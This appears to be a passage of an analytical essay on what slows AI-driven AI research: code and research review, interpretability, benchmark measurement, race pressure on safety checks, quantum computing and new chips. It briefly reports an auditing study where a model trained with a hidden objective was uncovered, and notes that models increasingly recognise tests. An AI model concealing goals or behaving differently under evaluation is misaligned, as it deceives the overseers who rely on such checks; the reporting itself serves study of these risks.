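Suppose an engineer used to spend one hour a day reviewing colleagues' code. If the amount of code grows eightfold, as it did at Anthropic, reviewing it with the same care would take eight hours, the whole working day. By Amdahl's law, faster coding adds almost nothing until review speeds up too.

In one Anthropic project in April 2026, Claude produced more than 800 fixes that made one class of errors a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Reviewing the fixes at 15 minutes each would take about 200 hours, or five working weeks. That is still far less than four years, but most of the human time would now go into checking.

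Anthropic has responded by having Claude review code as well. An automated reviewer checks each proposed change for bugs and security flaws before anyone can merge it. Anthropic ran the reviewer on its past code and found that using it on every change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai, its chat service.

Claude caught a third of the bugs in the test, all of which Anthropic's engineers had missed, so it would have been a valuable addition to human review. The result is weaker evidence that Claude could replace human reviewers, because the other two-thirds of the bugs would still have reached users. The test also left out bugs that people had caught, some of which Claude might miss. Anthropic doesn't say how often Claude raises false alarms, which also take up human time.

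People still need to review code that passes automatic tests. In March 2026 METR reported that project maintainers would reject about half of the code changes by recent AI agents that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real bug reports. Code can pass its tests and still be hard to maintain or break something that no test covers. Human feedback would have improved some of those changes, and models have improved since. By May, many of Anthropic's staff thought Claude's code was about as good as their own. Code of that quality would still need review, since companies review good engineers' code too.

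Research results are harder to review than code. A reviewer of an experiment has to judge whether the comparison was fair, whether a rerun would show the same gain, and whether the gain matters. Anthropic says that deciding which results to trust is one of the skills in which people still have an advantage over AI, and that its staff now have far more new ideas and tools than the company can pursue.

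### What interpretability methods can see

Review would go faster if people could look inside a model and see what a change had done. A single unit usually tells them little, because it may respond to several unrelated things. In 2023 and 2024 researchers turned to sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that translate a model's internal signals into a longer list of more meaningful ones. If x is the list of signals at one point in the model, the autoencoder calculates

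f = max(0, Wx + b)

x̂ = Vf + c

and training chooses W, V, b and c to minimise

|x − x̂|² + s × (sum of the entries of f)

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction of x. The second makes most entries of f zero, and a larger *s* leaves fewer nonzero. Each entry of f is called a feature, and many features match something a person can name, such as the Golden Gate Bridge or an error in a program.

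In May 2024 Anthropic trained an autoencoder with 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on any one token, and they accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the model's internal signals. The company estimated that finding all of the model's features this way would take far more compute than training the model had. OpenAI built a 16-million-feature autoencoder for GPT-4. When GPT-4 ran on the reconstructed signals, it performed like a model trained with about a tenth of the compute, so the part that the features leave out matters a great deal to performance.

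Features can also be less useful than simpler tools. In March 2025 a team at Google DeepMind tried to detect harmful intent in users' requests. One method was a linear probe, a weighted sum of the model's signals fitted to labelled examples, which can detect only what people have thought to label. The probe beat the methods based on sparse autoencoders, and the team decided to give autoencoders lower priority.

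Circuit tracing also follows how features affect each other. Anthropic's researchers applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku in March 2025. They replaced parts of the model with a more readable substitute and drew a graph of which features strengthened or weakened others as the model produced an answer. When the prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Texas became active first and then led to "Austin". When the researchers swapped in features for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento", which is good evidence that the model had used the intermediate step shown in the graph.

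The method gave the researchers satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, it captured only a fraction of the computation, and a person needed a few hours to understand what it showed for a prompt of a few dozen words. At three hours each, 1,000 prompts would take 3,000 hours, or about a year and a half of one person's work, and about 750 would remain unexplained. AI agents can now do part of this work, but doing it faster doesn't recover the computation that the substitute model leaves out.

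A developer could instead build models that are easier to interpret. In November 2025 OpenAI described small models with nearly all their weights fixed at zero, so each unit has few connections. The circuits that perform simple tasks were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models with similar loss. But these models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary ones of equal ability, so no company would build a frontier model this way.

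Even with a partial understanding of a model, researchers can find a serious fault. In another Anthropic experiment from 2025, one team trained a model to have a hidden objective, and four other teams tried to identify it. Three succeeded, using methods that included sparse autoencoders and searches of the training data. The team that failed could talk to the model but had no access to its weights or training data.

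These methods explain networks that have already been trained, so they are more useful for checking a model than for designing the next one. Architecture search requires predicting how a network will turn out before it is trained. Poli and colleagues could make this prediction for recall because it is a simple ability that is easy to test in a tiny network, but nobody has a comparable test for research judgement.

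### Why capabilities are getting harder to measure

Because developers can't see clearly how a model works inside, they rely on tests of what it can do, and these tests are becoming less precise. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, November 2026) reports that the abilities AI research draws on are also becoming harder to measure.

A test separates two models only if it contains tasks that one can do and the other can't. When METR's earlier test began to run out of such tasks, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). A successor could have had twice that horizon without the test clearly showing the difference.

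Harder tasks cost more to make because skilled people, as well as AI, have to attempt them. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a post on LessWrong, calculates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours and could easily cost over a million dollars. If the length of task AI can manage doubles every few months, the human time needed to test it grows at the same pace. METR has since added much longer tasks, but it will have to keep adding longer ones.

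The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. A government or company that sets a safety rule at a particular level of ability needs to know the horizon as well as the trend.

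Judgement is even harder to score. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the results useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. People have to grade this kind of work, which makes it slow to test and difficult to train on.

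The measured progress may therefore be less general than it looks. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that the speed-up was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared estimates of AI's 80% time horizon, the length of tasks it completes 80% of the time. The horizons estimated from benchmark scores were 33 times as long as the figure from real work inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one from Google. Differences in tasks and standards of success probably explain part of that gap, but even a much smaller gap would make benchmarks a poor guide to how much research a model can do alone.

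Models also increasingly recognise when they are being tested, which makes good behaviour in a test less reassuring.

### A limit that a developer can choose to ignore

How much the need to check models slows a company depends partly on its own standards, what the law requires, and what its rivals are doing. The company can use a model to build the next one before the checks are finished. A shortage of chips or power leaves less choice, since a data centre without electricity can't run a trial whatever its owner decides.

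Without a theory that predicts how well a design will perform, a developer who skips a trial has to guess the result. Companies can't remove this limit by choice. But no law of physics forbids a better theory, so a breakthrough by a person or an AI system could ease this limit much faster than the limit on electricity supply.

Competition pushes companies to spend less time checking their models. If two developers are level and one spends a month testing each new model, the other can use that month to get ahead. Anthropic thinks slowing AI development would probably be good if it could be done effectively, but warns that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it let the least cautious developers catch up. The company expects it would slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. Companies in several countries would have to prove to each other that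 they had stopped, which would be harder than verifying limits on missile silos because training runs are much easier to hide.

The reply is that skipping checks often wastes more time than it saves. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a change contains a serious error, and that a check would catch half of such errors. If an uncaught error ruins a training run that costs W, the check saves on average

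0.1 × 0.5 × W

That comes to $41,000 for the 70-billion-parameter trial priced earlier at $820,000, and $70 million for a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, which would cost about $1.4 billion at the same rental rate. Even a developer racing to be first would want a check that took a few engineers a week.

Finding an error later can be expensive too. If a developer adopts 64 changes together and the large model is worse than expected, one way to find a single faulty change is to retrain with half of the changes, see whether the fault remains, and keep halving the group that contains it. That takes six more training runs, which cost about $4.9 million in total for a model with 70 billion parameters. The search may fail if the fault comes from several changes acting together. Testing the changes separately on small models first might avoid the search, though some faults appear only in large models.

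This reply is convincing for errors that hurt the developer's own results, but much weaker for faults that don't lower the model's scores. A model that is slightly dishonest, or that would help someone build a weapon, may still train and sell perfectly well. If the developer bears only a tenth of the harm from such a fault, it gets only a tenth of the total benefit of checking for it. A profit-seeking company will therefore check enough to protect its training runs, but not necessarily enough to protect other people. Laws, customers and the staff's own principles may or may not make up the difference.

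Checks that protect the developer's compute will remain even in a fierce race, so they set a minimum delay to AI improvement. Developers can quickly cut back other checks under competitive pressure. A forecast that treats all of today's human review as a fixed delay could be badly wrong, because a company can remove much of that review by changing its policy.

### Whether AI could do the checking

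A company can also try to speed up its checks without weakening them. This already works well where an answer has a definite test. A proof checker can accept or reject a mathematical proof without human judgement, and a program can measure whether new code runs faster. The survey of 1,250 papers by Chen and colleagues ranks such signals, with formal verifiers at the top and a model's assessment of its own work at the bottom, and finds that the top-ranked signals produce the strongest self-improvement. Researchers have largely given up on having language models correct themselves without an outside signal, because such corrections can make answers worse.

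Of the 45 self-improving systems counted in *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026), 31 learn mainly from targets that a machine can check, such as test suites and answer keys, and 14 learn mainly from more open targets. This split may reflect what is easy to publish as much as what works, but it means researchers have less experience with automated checking for open targets, where it would save the most human time.

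AI reviewers are still unreliable on questions that call for careful reading. Chen, Zhu and Zheng used a language-model assistant for the first pass of their survey. A person then assessed 30 of the studies independently, and a third reader, who did not know which answers came from whom, settled the 177 disagreements and sided with the person in 174 of them. In an Anthropic experiment from July 2025, an AI agent looked for the hidden objective that the human teams had searched for and found it in 13% of its attempts. Combining the findings of many separate attempts raised the success rate to 42%. Current models are much stronger, so these results are better evidence of how hard the tasks are than of how well today's models can do them.

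Using several reviewers helps only if they make different mistakes. Three reviewers who each catch a third of the bugs will together miss about 30% if they work independently, but 67% if they all miss the same ones. In the second case, the extra two reviewers add cost without catching any more bugs. Copies of one model are likely to share blind spots, and models from different companies may share some too, as the judges in the self-play experiment did. Anthropic's evidence that Claude is getting better at research has the same weakness, since it relies partly on Claude as the judge.

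People could check such a system by examining a sample of the changes it approves. Suppose AI reviewers approve 10,000 changes and engineers examine 500 of them at random. If 2% of those 500 are faulty, the true rate is probably between about 1% and 3%. A sample of 500 gives nearly the same precision for a million changes, so the time people spend checking no longer has to grow with the amount of code. But if only one of the 10,000 changes is dangerous, the engineers have a 5% chance of seeing it.

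## What a quantum computer could and could not speed up

The hard part of using a quantum computer is getting the right answer out. People often omit this when they describe quantum computers as machines that could examine a million designs at once. A machine that could do this would loosen the limits on both compute and electricity, because developers pay for every candidate they test.

A quantum computer stores information in qubits. An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1, while a qubit can be in a superposition, a weighted combination of both. Twenty qubits can hold a combination of all 2²⁰ (about a million) 20-bit strings. Each string has a weight called an amplitude, which can be negative. Measuring the qubits gives just one string at random, with a probability equal to the square of its amplitude. A useful quantum algorithm therefore has to shrink the amplitudes of wrong answers before the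 measurement. Qubits are also fragile, so a large machine needs error correction, which spreads each reliable "logical" qubit over hundreds or thousands of physical ones and constantly checks them for errors.

### Grover's search

In 1996 the computer scientist Lov Grover found a way to do this for search. Suppose there are a million candidate networks and exactly one of them reaches a target accuracy. The computer starts with all million in an equal superposition, each with an amplitude of 0.001. It then repeats two operations:

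1. It evaluates the candidates in superposition and flips the sign of the amplitude of the one that reaches the target, from 0.001 to −0.001.
2. It replaces every amplitude with twice the average minus the old value. The average is still almost exactly 0.001, so the other candidates hardly change, while the target's amplitude becomes 0.002 + 0.001 = 0.003.

Each round adds about 0.002 to the target's amplitude at first, and less as it approaches 1:

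| Rounds | Amplitude of the target | Chance of measuring it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.0001% |
| 1 | 0.003 | 0.0009% |
| 100 | 0.20 | 4% |
| 393 | 0.71 | 50% |
| 785 | 1.00 | almost 100% |
| 1,570 | 0.0006 | almost 0% |

The computer has to stop after the right number of rounds, because further rounds reduce the chance of finding the answer. For N candidates, the best number is about (π/4) × √N, which is 785 for a million. An ordinary search of a million candidates needs 500,000 evaluations on average and up to a million at worst. The quantum speed-up is quadratic, so searching a hundred times as many candidates takes only ten times as many evaluations.

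A developer usually wants the best candidate and doesn't know beforehand how good it will be. Grover adaptive search, which *Quantum-Accelerated Self-Consistent Field* (2026) applies to chemistry, finds a candidate that beats the current best, raises the target to match it and searches again. Repeating the search takes more than 785 evaluations, but the number still grows with the square root of N.

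### Training inside a superposition

The figure of 785 counts each evaluation as one step. In architecture search, an evaluation means training a network, and the quantum computer has to do all of that training itself, because Grover's method requires the scores of all the candidates in superposition, and an ordinary chip trains one definite candidate and returns its score. Loading scores from ordinary chips into the quantum computer wouldn't help, because the developer would have to train all million networks first and would then already know which was best.

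A quantum computer would train a model very slowly. According to *On Reaction Depth and Fast Fault-Tolerant Boolean Logic* (Kang, Cowtan and colleagues, 2026), researchers expect error-corrected machines to perform between a thousand and a million logical steps per second. At a million FLOP per second, performed one after another, the example trial with 7 billion parameters would take 5.9 × 10¹⁵ seconds, or about 187 million years. The computer would also have to run the training backwards after each evaluation to clear intermediate results that would otherwise spoil the cancellation. The whole search would take nearly 300 billion years, about twenty times the age of the universe.

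Parallel operation would help a great deal, but it would take an impractical amount of hardware. At 6,500 trials a day, Colossus 2 could train all million candidates in about 154 days. To match it, a quantum computer would have to finish 1,570 training runs in the same time, counting both forward and backward runs. That allows about 2.4 hours per run, which would require about 700 billion units working in parallel, each performing a million FLOP per second. Storing the weights alone, at 16 bits each, would take 112 billion logical qubits.

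Beyond some point, more units stop helping, because each update to the weights depends on the one before. Suppose the training makes 35,000 updates, each update needs 10,000 sequential arithmetic operations, and each operation takes 100 logical steps. The training then takes 35 billion sequential steps, or almost ten hours at a million steps per second, however many qubits the machine has. The search would take about 21 months, and Colossus 2 would still finish first. On these assumptions, the quantum computer would be faster only with more than about 17 million candidates, and at that number either machine would need seven years.

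A developer can shorten the sequence of steps by using yet more qubits. Kang and colleagues proved that a quantum computer can carry out any logical function in a fixed number of steps, but the number of extra qubits it needs grows exponentially with the number of input bits. For a function of two 16-bit numbers, such as their product, it would need on the order of 2³², or 4 billion, extra qubits.

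Splitting the candidates among several quantum computers helps less than splitting them among ordinary chips. If 100 quantum computers each search 10,000 of a million candidates, each needs about 79 evaluations, compared with about 785 for one machine searching them all. The search therefore runs only ten times as fast, whereas 100 times as many ordinary chips would make an ordinary search 100 times as fast.

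### Why quadratic speed-ups rarely pay

The same trouble affects much simpler evaluations. Babbush, McClean and colleagues (2020), in *Focus beyond quadratic speedups for error-corrected quantum advantage*, a paper from Google's quantum computing group, worked out how long a problem must run before a quantum computer wins. Suppose it needs M evaluations that take t_Q seconds each, while an ordinary computer needs M² evaluations that take t_C seconds each. The quantum computer is faster only if M is greater than t_Q/t_C, so the shortest run in which it can win lasts

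t_Q² / t_C

Error correction makes t_Q very large. The basic logic gate in their design, the Toffoli gate, takes about 170 microseconds because the machine must prepare a special high-quality quantum state for each gate. An ordinary processor completes a comparable operation in less than a nanosecond.

Their main example is simulated annealing, a common optimisation method that tries random changes and gradually becomes less willing to accept bad ones. For a problem with 512 variables, one step takes 0.44 seconds on the quantum computer and 7 nanoseconds on an ordinary processor. The break-even times, including those for hypothetical cubic and quartic speed-ups, are:

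| Speed-up | Against one processor | Against 1,000 | Against a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 320 days | 880 years | 880,000 years |
| Cubic | 58 minutes | 1.3 days | 40 days |
| Quartic | 2.9 minutes | 29 minutes | 4.9 hours |

Because t_Q enters the formula squared, gates 1,000 times as fast would cut the 880 years in the quadratic row to under eight hours, though Babbush and colleagues think such gates would probably require a major breakthrough. A useful quantum search is much further out of reach when each trial trains a network. For a search over the 7-billion-parameter trials to break even within a year against a single GPU, the quantum computer would have to train about 270 million times as fast as one that performs a million FLOP per second.

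Hoefler, Häner and Troyer (2023), in *Disentangling Hype from Practicality*, asked how complicated each evaluation could be if a quantum computer had to outperform one ordinary chip within about two weeks. They assumed it had 10,000 logical qubits, a gate time of 10 microseconds and perfect connections between all its qubits. With a quadratic speed-up, each evaluation could contain at most 68 simple logical operations, or a fifth of one 16-bit multiplication. A quartic speed-up would allow 2.8 million multiplications, still far fewer than the 5.9 × 10²¹ FLOP in the example trial.

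Newer estimates support the same conclusion. In *Kardashev scale Quantum Computing for Bitcoin Mining*, Dallaire-Demers (2026) estimated the hardware and power needed to run a complete Grover search on a real task. Bitcoin miners look for an input that a scrambling function turns into a small enough number, and each attempt is quick. In the easiest case studied, an ordinary miner needs about 4.3 billion attempts, which a modern mining chip makes with less than a tenth of a joule. A quantum miner would need around 100 million physical qubits and 10 gigawatts, about ten times the IT power of Colossus 2. At Bitcoin's actual difficulty in January 2025, it would need about 10²⁵ watts, a few per cent of the Sun's output.

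Earlier proofs showed that a constant error rate in each evaluation could destroy Grover's advantage, but *Oracle Distillation* (2026) shows that the advantage can survive a more local kind of noise if the error rate stays below about 5 in 10,000. This removes one theoretical obstacle, but each evaluation still requires as many resources as before. The textbook *Understanding Quantum Information and Computation* (2025) describes a practical gain from Grover's algorithm as unlikely any time soon but does not rule one out for later generations of hardware.

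### Loading the data

Other quantum algorithms could give exponential speed-ups in linear algebra, which makes up most of the arithmetic in a training run. But they work on data that is already in superposition, and training data is stored on ordinary disks. Hoefler and colleagues estimate that their future machine could read a gigabit per second, a ten-thousandth of the rate of an ordinary chip. Loading the 140 billion tokens of the example trial, at two bytes each, would take about 37 minutes, compared with a fifth of a second on the ordinary chip. This delay can cancel the gain from an algorithm whose advantage is finishing quickly, though it hardly matters in a calculation that lasts millions of years. Reading out the results is also slow, because one measurement can't reveal 7 billion trained weights.

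In *Exponential quantum advantage in processing massive classical data*, Zhao, Zlokapa and colleagues (2026) found a way to avoid storing the data. Their quantum computer reads one example at a time, uses it to rotate its qubits slightly, and discards it. The rotations add up to the operation the algorithm needs. They proved that a small quantum computer can use this method to sort data into categories or find its main patterns, while an ordinary computer reading the same examples would need exponentially more memory. In simulations with film reviews and genetic data, the quantum method needed fewer than 60 logical qubits, while the ordinary methods it replaced had to store between ten thousand and a million times as many numbers.

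This does save memory, but developers of AI models need to save time. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary computer with enough memory to hold the data may be faster in practice. Their method doesn't make Grover's search practical either. The number of examples it reads grows with the number of candidates times the square of the number of evaluations. For 785 evaluations among a million candidates, it would read about 600 billion examples, each a score that somebody has already obtained by training a network.

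### What the Aaronson-Ambainis theorem rules out

For some problems, a quantum algorithm can do far better than Grover's. Peter Shor's 1994 algorithm factors large numbers exponentially faster than any known method for ordinary computers, because factoring contains a hidden repeating pattern that a quantum computer can detect. In 2008 Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis conjectured that no such exponential speedup exists for yes-or-no questions on random data, which has no such pattern.

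The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture has been proved. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) reports that a research system at the startup Physical Superintelligence, running an unreleased Anthropic model, found a proof on the third day of a run. The proof checker Lean accepted it, and Blanc, Docter and colleagues worked through the argument and explained it for other experts in *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* (2026).

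The theorem counts how many times a computer has to look at its input, a long string of bits. If a quantum computer looks T times, its probability of answering yes is a polynomial in those bits, of degree at most 2T. One of PSI's examples of a polynomial is

f = 0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃

where each x is 0 or 1. Changing x₄ moves the result by 0.5, and changing any other bit moves it by at most 0.2, so a computer that reads x₄ first learns most of what it needs. The theorem guarantees that every such polynomial has an influential bit unless its value hardly varies. An ordinary computer can therefore read the most influential bit, work out which bit matters most after that, and continue until the answer is nearly certain. For most random strings, the number of bits it has to read grows only as a fixed power of T.

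In architecture search, the string could have one bit for each candidate, set to 1 if the candidate reaches the target. If the bits were random, a quantum computer would not need exponentially fewer evaluations than an ordinary computer to determine, for instance, whether most candidates reach the target. The theorem does not cover finding a candidate that does, which is a search problem. But mathematicians proved in the 1990s that no quantum algorithm can beat Grover's square-root speedup for search when the candidates have no structure to exploit.

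The theorem does not affect Shor's algorithm or the simulation of physics and chemistry, according to Aaronson (2026) in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, which corrects a widely shared claim that the theorem ends hopes of quantum supremacy. A 2022 result also shows that exponential speed-ups are possible for certain specially constructed search problems, even on random data. Swayne (2026), in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups*, notes that the theorem limits how often a computer reads its input, not how long it spends calculating.

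Similar real architectures tend to perform similarly, so their scores aren't random. Classical methods such as Bayesian optimisation and scaling laws already exploit this. An exponential quantum advantage would need a pattern that only a quantum computer can use efficiently, and nobody has shown that architecture scores contain one.

### Quantum proposals for AI development

In *Quantum-Enhanced Neural Architecture Search (Q-NAS)*, Patil proposes giving each possible architecture its own quantum state, then using quantum optimisation to raise the probability of the best one. The framework is theoretical, and Patil reports no measured speed-up and notes that the field lacks thorough comparisons with the best non-quantum searches.

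The proposal has the same obstacle as Grover's search, even in a tiny problem. Five qubits could encode all 18 candidates for the plant-recognising network, but the quantum computer can't favour the good ones without scores that come only from training.

Patil also describes quantum annealing for hyperparameters. A quantum annealer is a special-purpose machine whose qubits settle towards a state of low energy. To use one, a developer writes a formula for the energy that gives better settings lower values. Ten settings with four possible values each need 20 bits. A typical formula has one constant, a term for each bit and a term for each pair of bits, or 1 + 20 + 190 = 211 numbers. Estimating them from scratch takes at least 211 trials, which would cost about $1.7 million for the 7-billion-parameter model. An ordinary laptop could then check all of the roughly one million combinations in the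 formula within seconds, so an annealer would save only seconds. With hundreds of settings, an annealer would have a harder problem to solve, but the developer would need even more trials to write the formula.

The most concrete proposal changes the language model itself. Aizpurua, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Quantum-enhanced Large Language Models on Quantum Hardware via Cayley Unitary Adapters*, added a small quantum module to Llama 3.1 8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. Just before one layer, the module splits the model's 4,096 signals into groups of four and rotates each group. A rotation of four numbers fits on two qubits. They trained the rotations on ordinary hardware, then ran them on a 156-qubit IBM chip. They also tried larger modules on ordinary hardware:

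| Module added | Trained parameters | Perplexity | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 8.877 | – |
| 1,024 two-qubit rotations | 6,144 | 8.752 | 1.4% |
| One rotation of all 4,096 signals | 8.4 million | 8.618 | 2.9% |
| Ordinary matrix with no restrictions | 16.8 million | 8.585 | 3.3% |

The two-qubit module gains a surprising amount for so few parameters, but an ordinary computer can calculate its rotations exactly, so the gain comes from the rotations rather than the quantum chip. The IBM chip took about three minutes to process the first token and nearly four and a half hours to process an 83-token sequence. The module does about 16,000 multiplications per token, which a GPU could finish in microseconds. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, the modified model scored 69.5%, compared with 69.3% for the original.

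Aizpurua and colleagues say they are not claiming a computational advantage. They see the experiment as a first step towards larger modules, since a circuit of 200 layers on ten qubits could describe a complicated rotation with about 2,000 parameters instead of 524,000. But an ordinary computer can easily simulate ten qubits, so any advantage would have to come from much larger circuits, which present hardware is far from being able to run. When the team simulated the chip's noise in a smaller language model, moving from two-qubit to three-qubit blocks raised perplexity 35-fold, and four-qubit blocks produced random tokens. Even a perfect version would make one model slightly better without reducing the compute cost of the next trial.

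### Materials for better chips

Quantum computers are much more promising for simulating matter. Electrons in a material obey quantum mechanics, and describing 50 interacting two-state particles exactly takes 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, amplitudes. Each added particle doubles the number of amplitudes an ordinary computer must store, while a quantum computer needs only about one more qubit. Hoefler and colleagues consider chemistry and materials science the most promising applications because they need little input data and offer an exponential speed-up.

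Some of these calculations look feasible on a future machine. *Strategic Plan for Neutral Atom Quantum Computation* (2026) estimates that broad practical uses, including chemistry and materials, will take between 10⁹ and 10¹² quantum operations. A machine that performs a million operations per second in sequence would need between 17 minutes and 12 days. At a thousand per second, it would need between 12 days and 32 years. Many calculations also need thousands of repetitions, so the machine's speed still matters a great deal.

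A successful quantum simulation might identify a material for transistors that leak less current or for memory that uses less energy, though ordinary computers already simulate many materials well enough to compete. To use the material, chipmakers would have to produce it, adapt their factories to it and build the chips. Those chips could eventually make every trial cheaper, but they would help AI developers only years after the quantum calculation finished.

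### Quantum hardware in late 2026

The experiments so far are small. *Strategic Plan for Neutral Atom Quantum Computation* puts recent demonstrations of quantum advantage on artificial problems at a few thousand operations, hundreds of thousands of times fewer than the low end for chemistry. On the IBM chip that ran the language-model module, a typical two-qubit gate fails about once in 560 uses. *Demonstration of measurement-free universal fault-tolerant quantum computation* (2025) reports a Grover search of an eight-item list on three logical qubits. With two correct answers on the list, Grover's method needs one evaluation, compared with an average of three for an ordinary search.

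Quantum computers are growing, and the number of qubits they need is falling even faster. *Mind the gaps* (2025) cites a system that kept 3,000 physical qubits in continuous operation, and a 2026 design for breaking RSA-2048 encryption with 100,000 physical qubits, down from the leading estimate of 20 million in 2019. A similar 200-fold saving would not help architecture search much, because the example model's weights would still need the equivalent of more than 500 million of today's logical qubits.

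## Which limit new chips would loosen first

Quantum computers can't train networks at a useful speed, so AI developers will need other kinds of chip to run more trials. A new chip might make computing cheaper, reduce its electricity use, or both. A chip that could run finished models but not train them would help a company that relies on many AI agents, but it would not make trials cheaper.

### Lower precision and specialised digital chips

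The easiest way to speed up a digital chip is to make its arithmetic less exact. Numbers with fewer bits need smaller multipliers and less memory. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (updated November 2026) gives the rule of thumb that halving the number of bits roughly doubles a chip's speed. Developers have gone from 32 bits to 16, then to 8, and now sometimes to 4.

In Nvidia's 4-bit format, a number can only be 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, or the negative of one of these. To cover a wider range, the chip multiplies each group of 16 numbers by a shared scale, which it stores with them. If the scale is 0.008, a weight of 0.048 becomes 6, which is exact, while −0.031 becomes −4, which stands for −0.032. Over thousands of multiplications, most of these rounding errors cancel out.

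Low-precision arithmetic works for training models as well as for running them. The Chinese company DeepSeek used mostly 8-bit arithmetic in 2024 to train V3, a model with 671 billion parameters. In 2025 Nvidia's researchers trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens, mostly in 4 bits. The model scored 62.58% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, compared with 62.62% for the same model trained in 8 bits.

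If each halving of precision doubled the speed, going from 16-bit to 4-bit numbers would cut the cost of the 7-billion-parameter trial from $8,200 to about $2,050, and its electricity use from 5.7 megawatt-hours to 1.4. The real saving is smaller because some layers need higher precision. Developers also can't reduce precision much further, since a 2-bit number has only four values. Epoch AI thinks developers had already captured most of the easy gains by 2025.

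Specialised digital chips save energy and time by moving numbers around less. Google's tensor processing unit (TPU) has a grid of multipliers that pass numbers directly to their neighbours. In a grid 128 multipliers wide, the chip can fetch a number once and use it 128 times. TPUs are good at training, and Google uses them to train Gemini. Nvidia's GPUs now contain similar matrix units, which has narrowed the difference between the designs.

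Custom chips look much cheaper than Nvidia's, but much of that advantage comes from avoiding Nvidia's large profit margin. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 a dollar spent on Google's TPU v6e bought 5.9 times as much peak performance as a dollar spent on Nvidia's H100. The figure was 4.4 for Amazon's Trainium2 and 2.3 for Nvidia's GB300. These estimates use what Google and Amazon pay their manufacturing partners, while Nvidia's prices include its margin. A developer who rents TPUs from Google pays Google's margin instead.

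### Analog computing in memory

A digital chip spends much of its energy fetching weights from memory. Analog in-memory computing avoids this by doing the multiplication where the weights are. Each weight is the electrical conductance G of a tiny memory cell in a grid. The chip applies a voltage V to each row, and the current through each cell is G × V. The currents in a column add up on their own, so the total for column j is

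I_j = G_1j × V_1 + G_2j × V_2 + … + G_nj × V_n

This is one entry of the matrix product the network needs. A grid of 512 by 512 cells does about 262,000 multiplications at once without moving any weights.

In 2023, researchers at IBM described an analog chip that performed up to 12.4 trillion operations per second per watt. Nvidia's B200 can reach about 4.5 trillion with 8-bit numbers and 9 trillion with 4-bit ones. The IBM chip used an older manufacturing process, so a newer version could widen the gap. Five of the IBM chips ran a speech-recognition network with 45 million weights almost as accurately as ordinary software. The network in the example trial is more than 150 times as large.

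Fitting a language model on such chips takes a lot of silicon. *3D-NAND-CIM* (2026) describes an analog design based on flash memory, the kind in solid-state drives, that holds 4.8 million weights per square millimetre. At that density, 7 billion weights would need about 1,460 square millimetres, nearly twice the area of an H100's main chip. A model with a trillion weights would fill almost three silicon wafers, whereas four of Nvidia's B300 chips could hold it in their memory at 8 bits per weight.

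Analog cells are also noisy, and their conductances drift over time. In 2025 an IBM-led team retrained two small language models to tolerate simulated analog noise, and they did about as well as ordinary versions with 4-bit weights. *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators* (2026) looks for a way to avoid the retraining, which would matter to a company that releases a new model every few months.

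Training a model on analog chips is much harder than running one because training constantly changes the weights. A typical update is often smaller than the error in setting the cell that stores the weight. Rewriting also wears cells out. A flash cell survives between about a thousand and a hundred thousand rewrites, while the example trial makes around 35,000 updates. *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* (2025), a survey, considers analog chips well suited to running models with fixed weights but calls training across many kinds of model an open problem. One approach uses analog grids for the large multiplications and digital circuits to keep exact weights and calculate the updates. *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* (2026) cites a first demonstration of an advanced training method on analog hardware in 2025, so the problem may be solvable.

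An analog chip that only ran finished models could still free electricity for more trials. Suppose 40% of a site's electricity goes to running agents and serving customers, and analog chips cut that use to a tenth. The site could then use 96% of its electricity for trials instead of 60%, enough for 1.6 times as many. The benefit grows as companies use more agents. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the value of OpenAI researchers' coding-agent use has recently doubled about every month.

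### Optical computing

An optical chip represents numbers by the strength of light. The light passes through adjustable components that act as weights, the beams combine, and detectors measure the result. The multiplication uses very little energy, but the lasers, converters and control circuits use a good deal. For an n × n matrix, the chip performs n² multiplications while converting only n numbers into light and n results back into digital form. A 64 × 64 matrix therefore needs 128 conversions for 4,096 multiplications, and larger matrices need fewer conversions per multiplication.

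That advantage shrinks when the weights have to change. A 64 × 64 matrix holds only 4,096 weights, so a 7-billion-parameter model would have to pass through it in about 1.7 million pieces, each fetched from electronic memory. In 2025, Lightmatter described in *Nature* an optical processor that could run the language model BERT and play simple video games. It did 65.5 trillion operations per second on about 80 watts, or 0.8 trillion per watt, less than the H100's 16-bit peak of 1.4 trillion. Optical chips can therefore run real networks accurately, but not yet more efficiently than GPUs.

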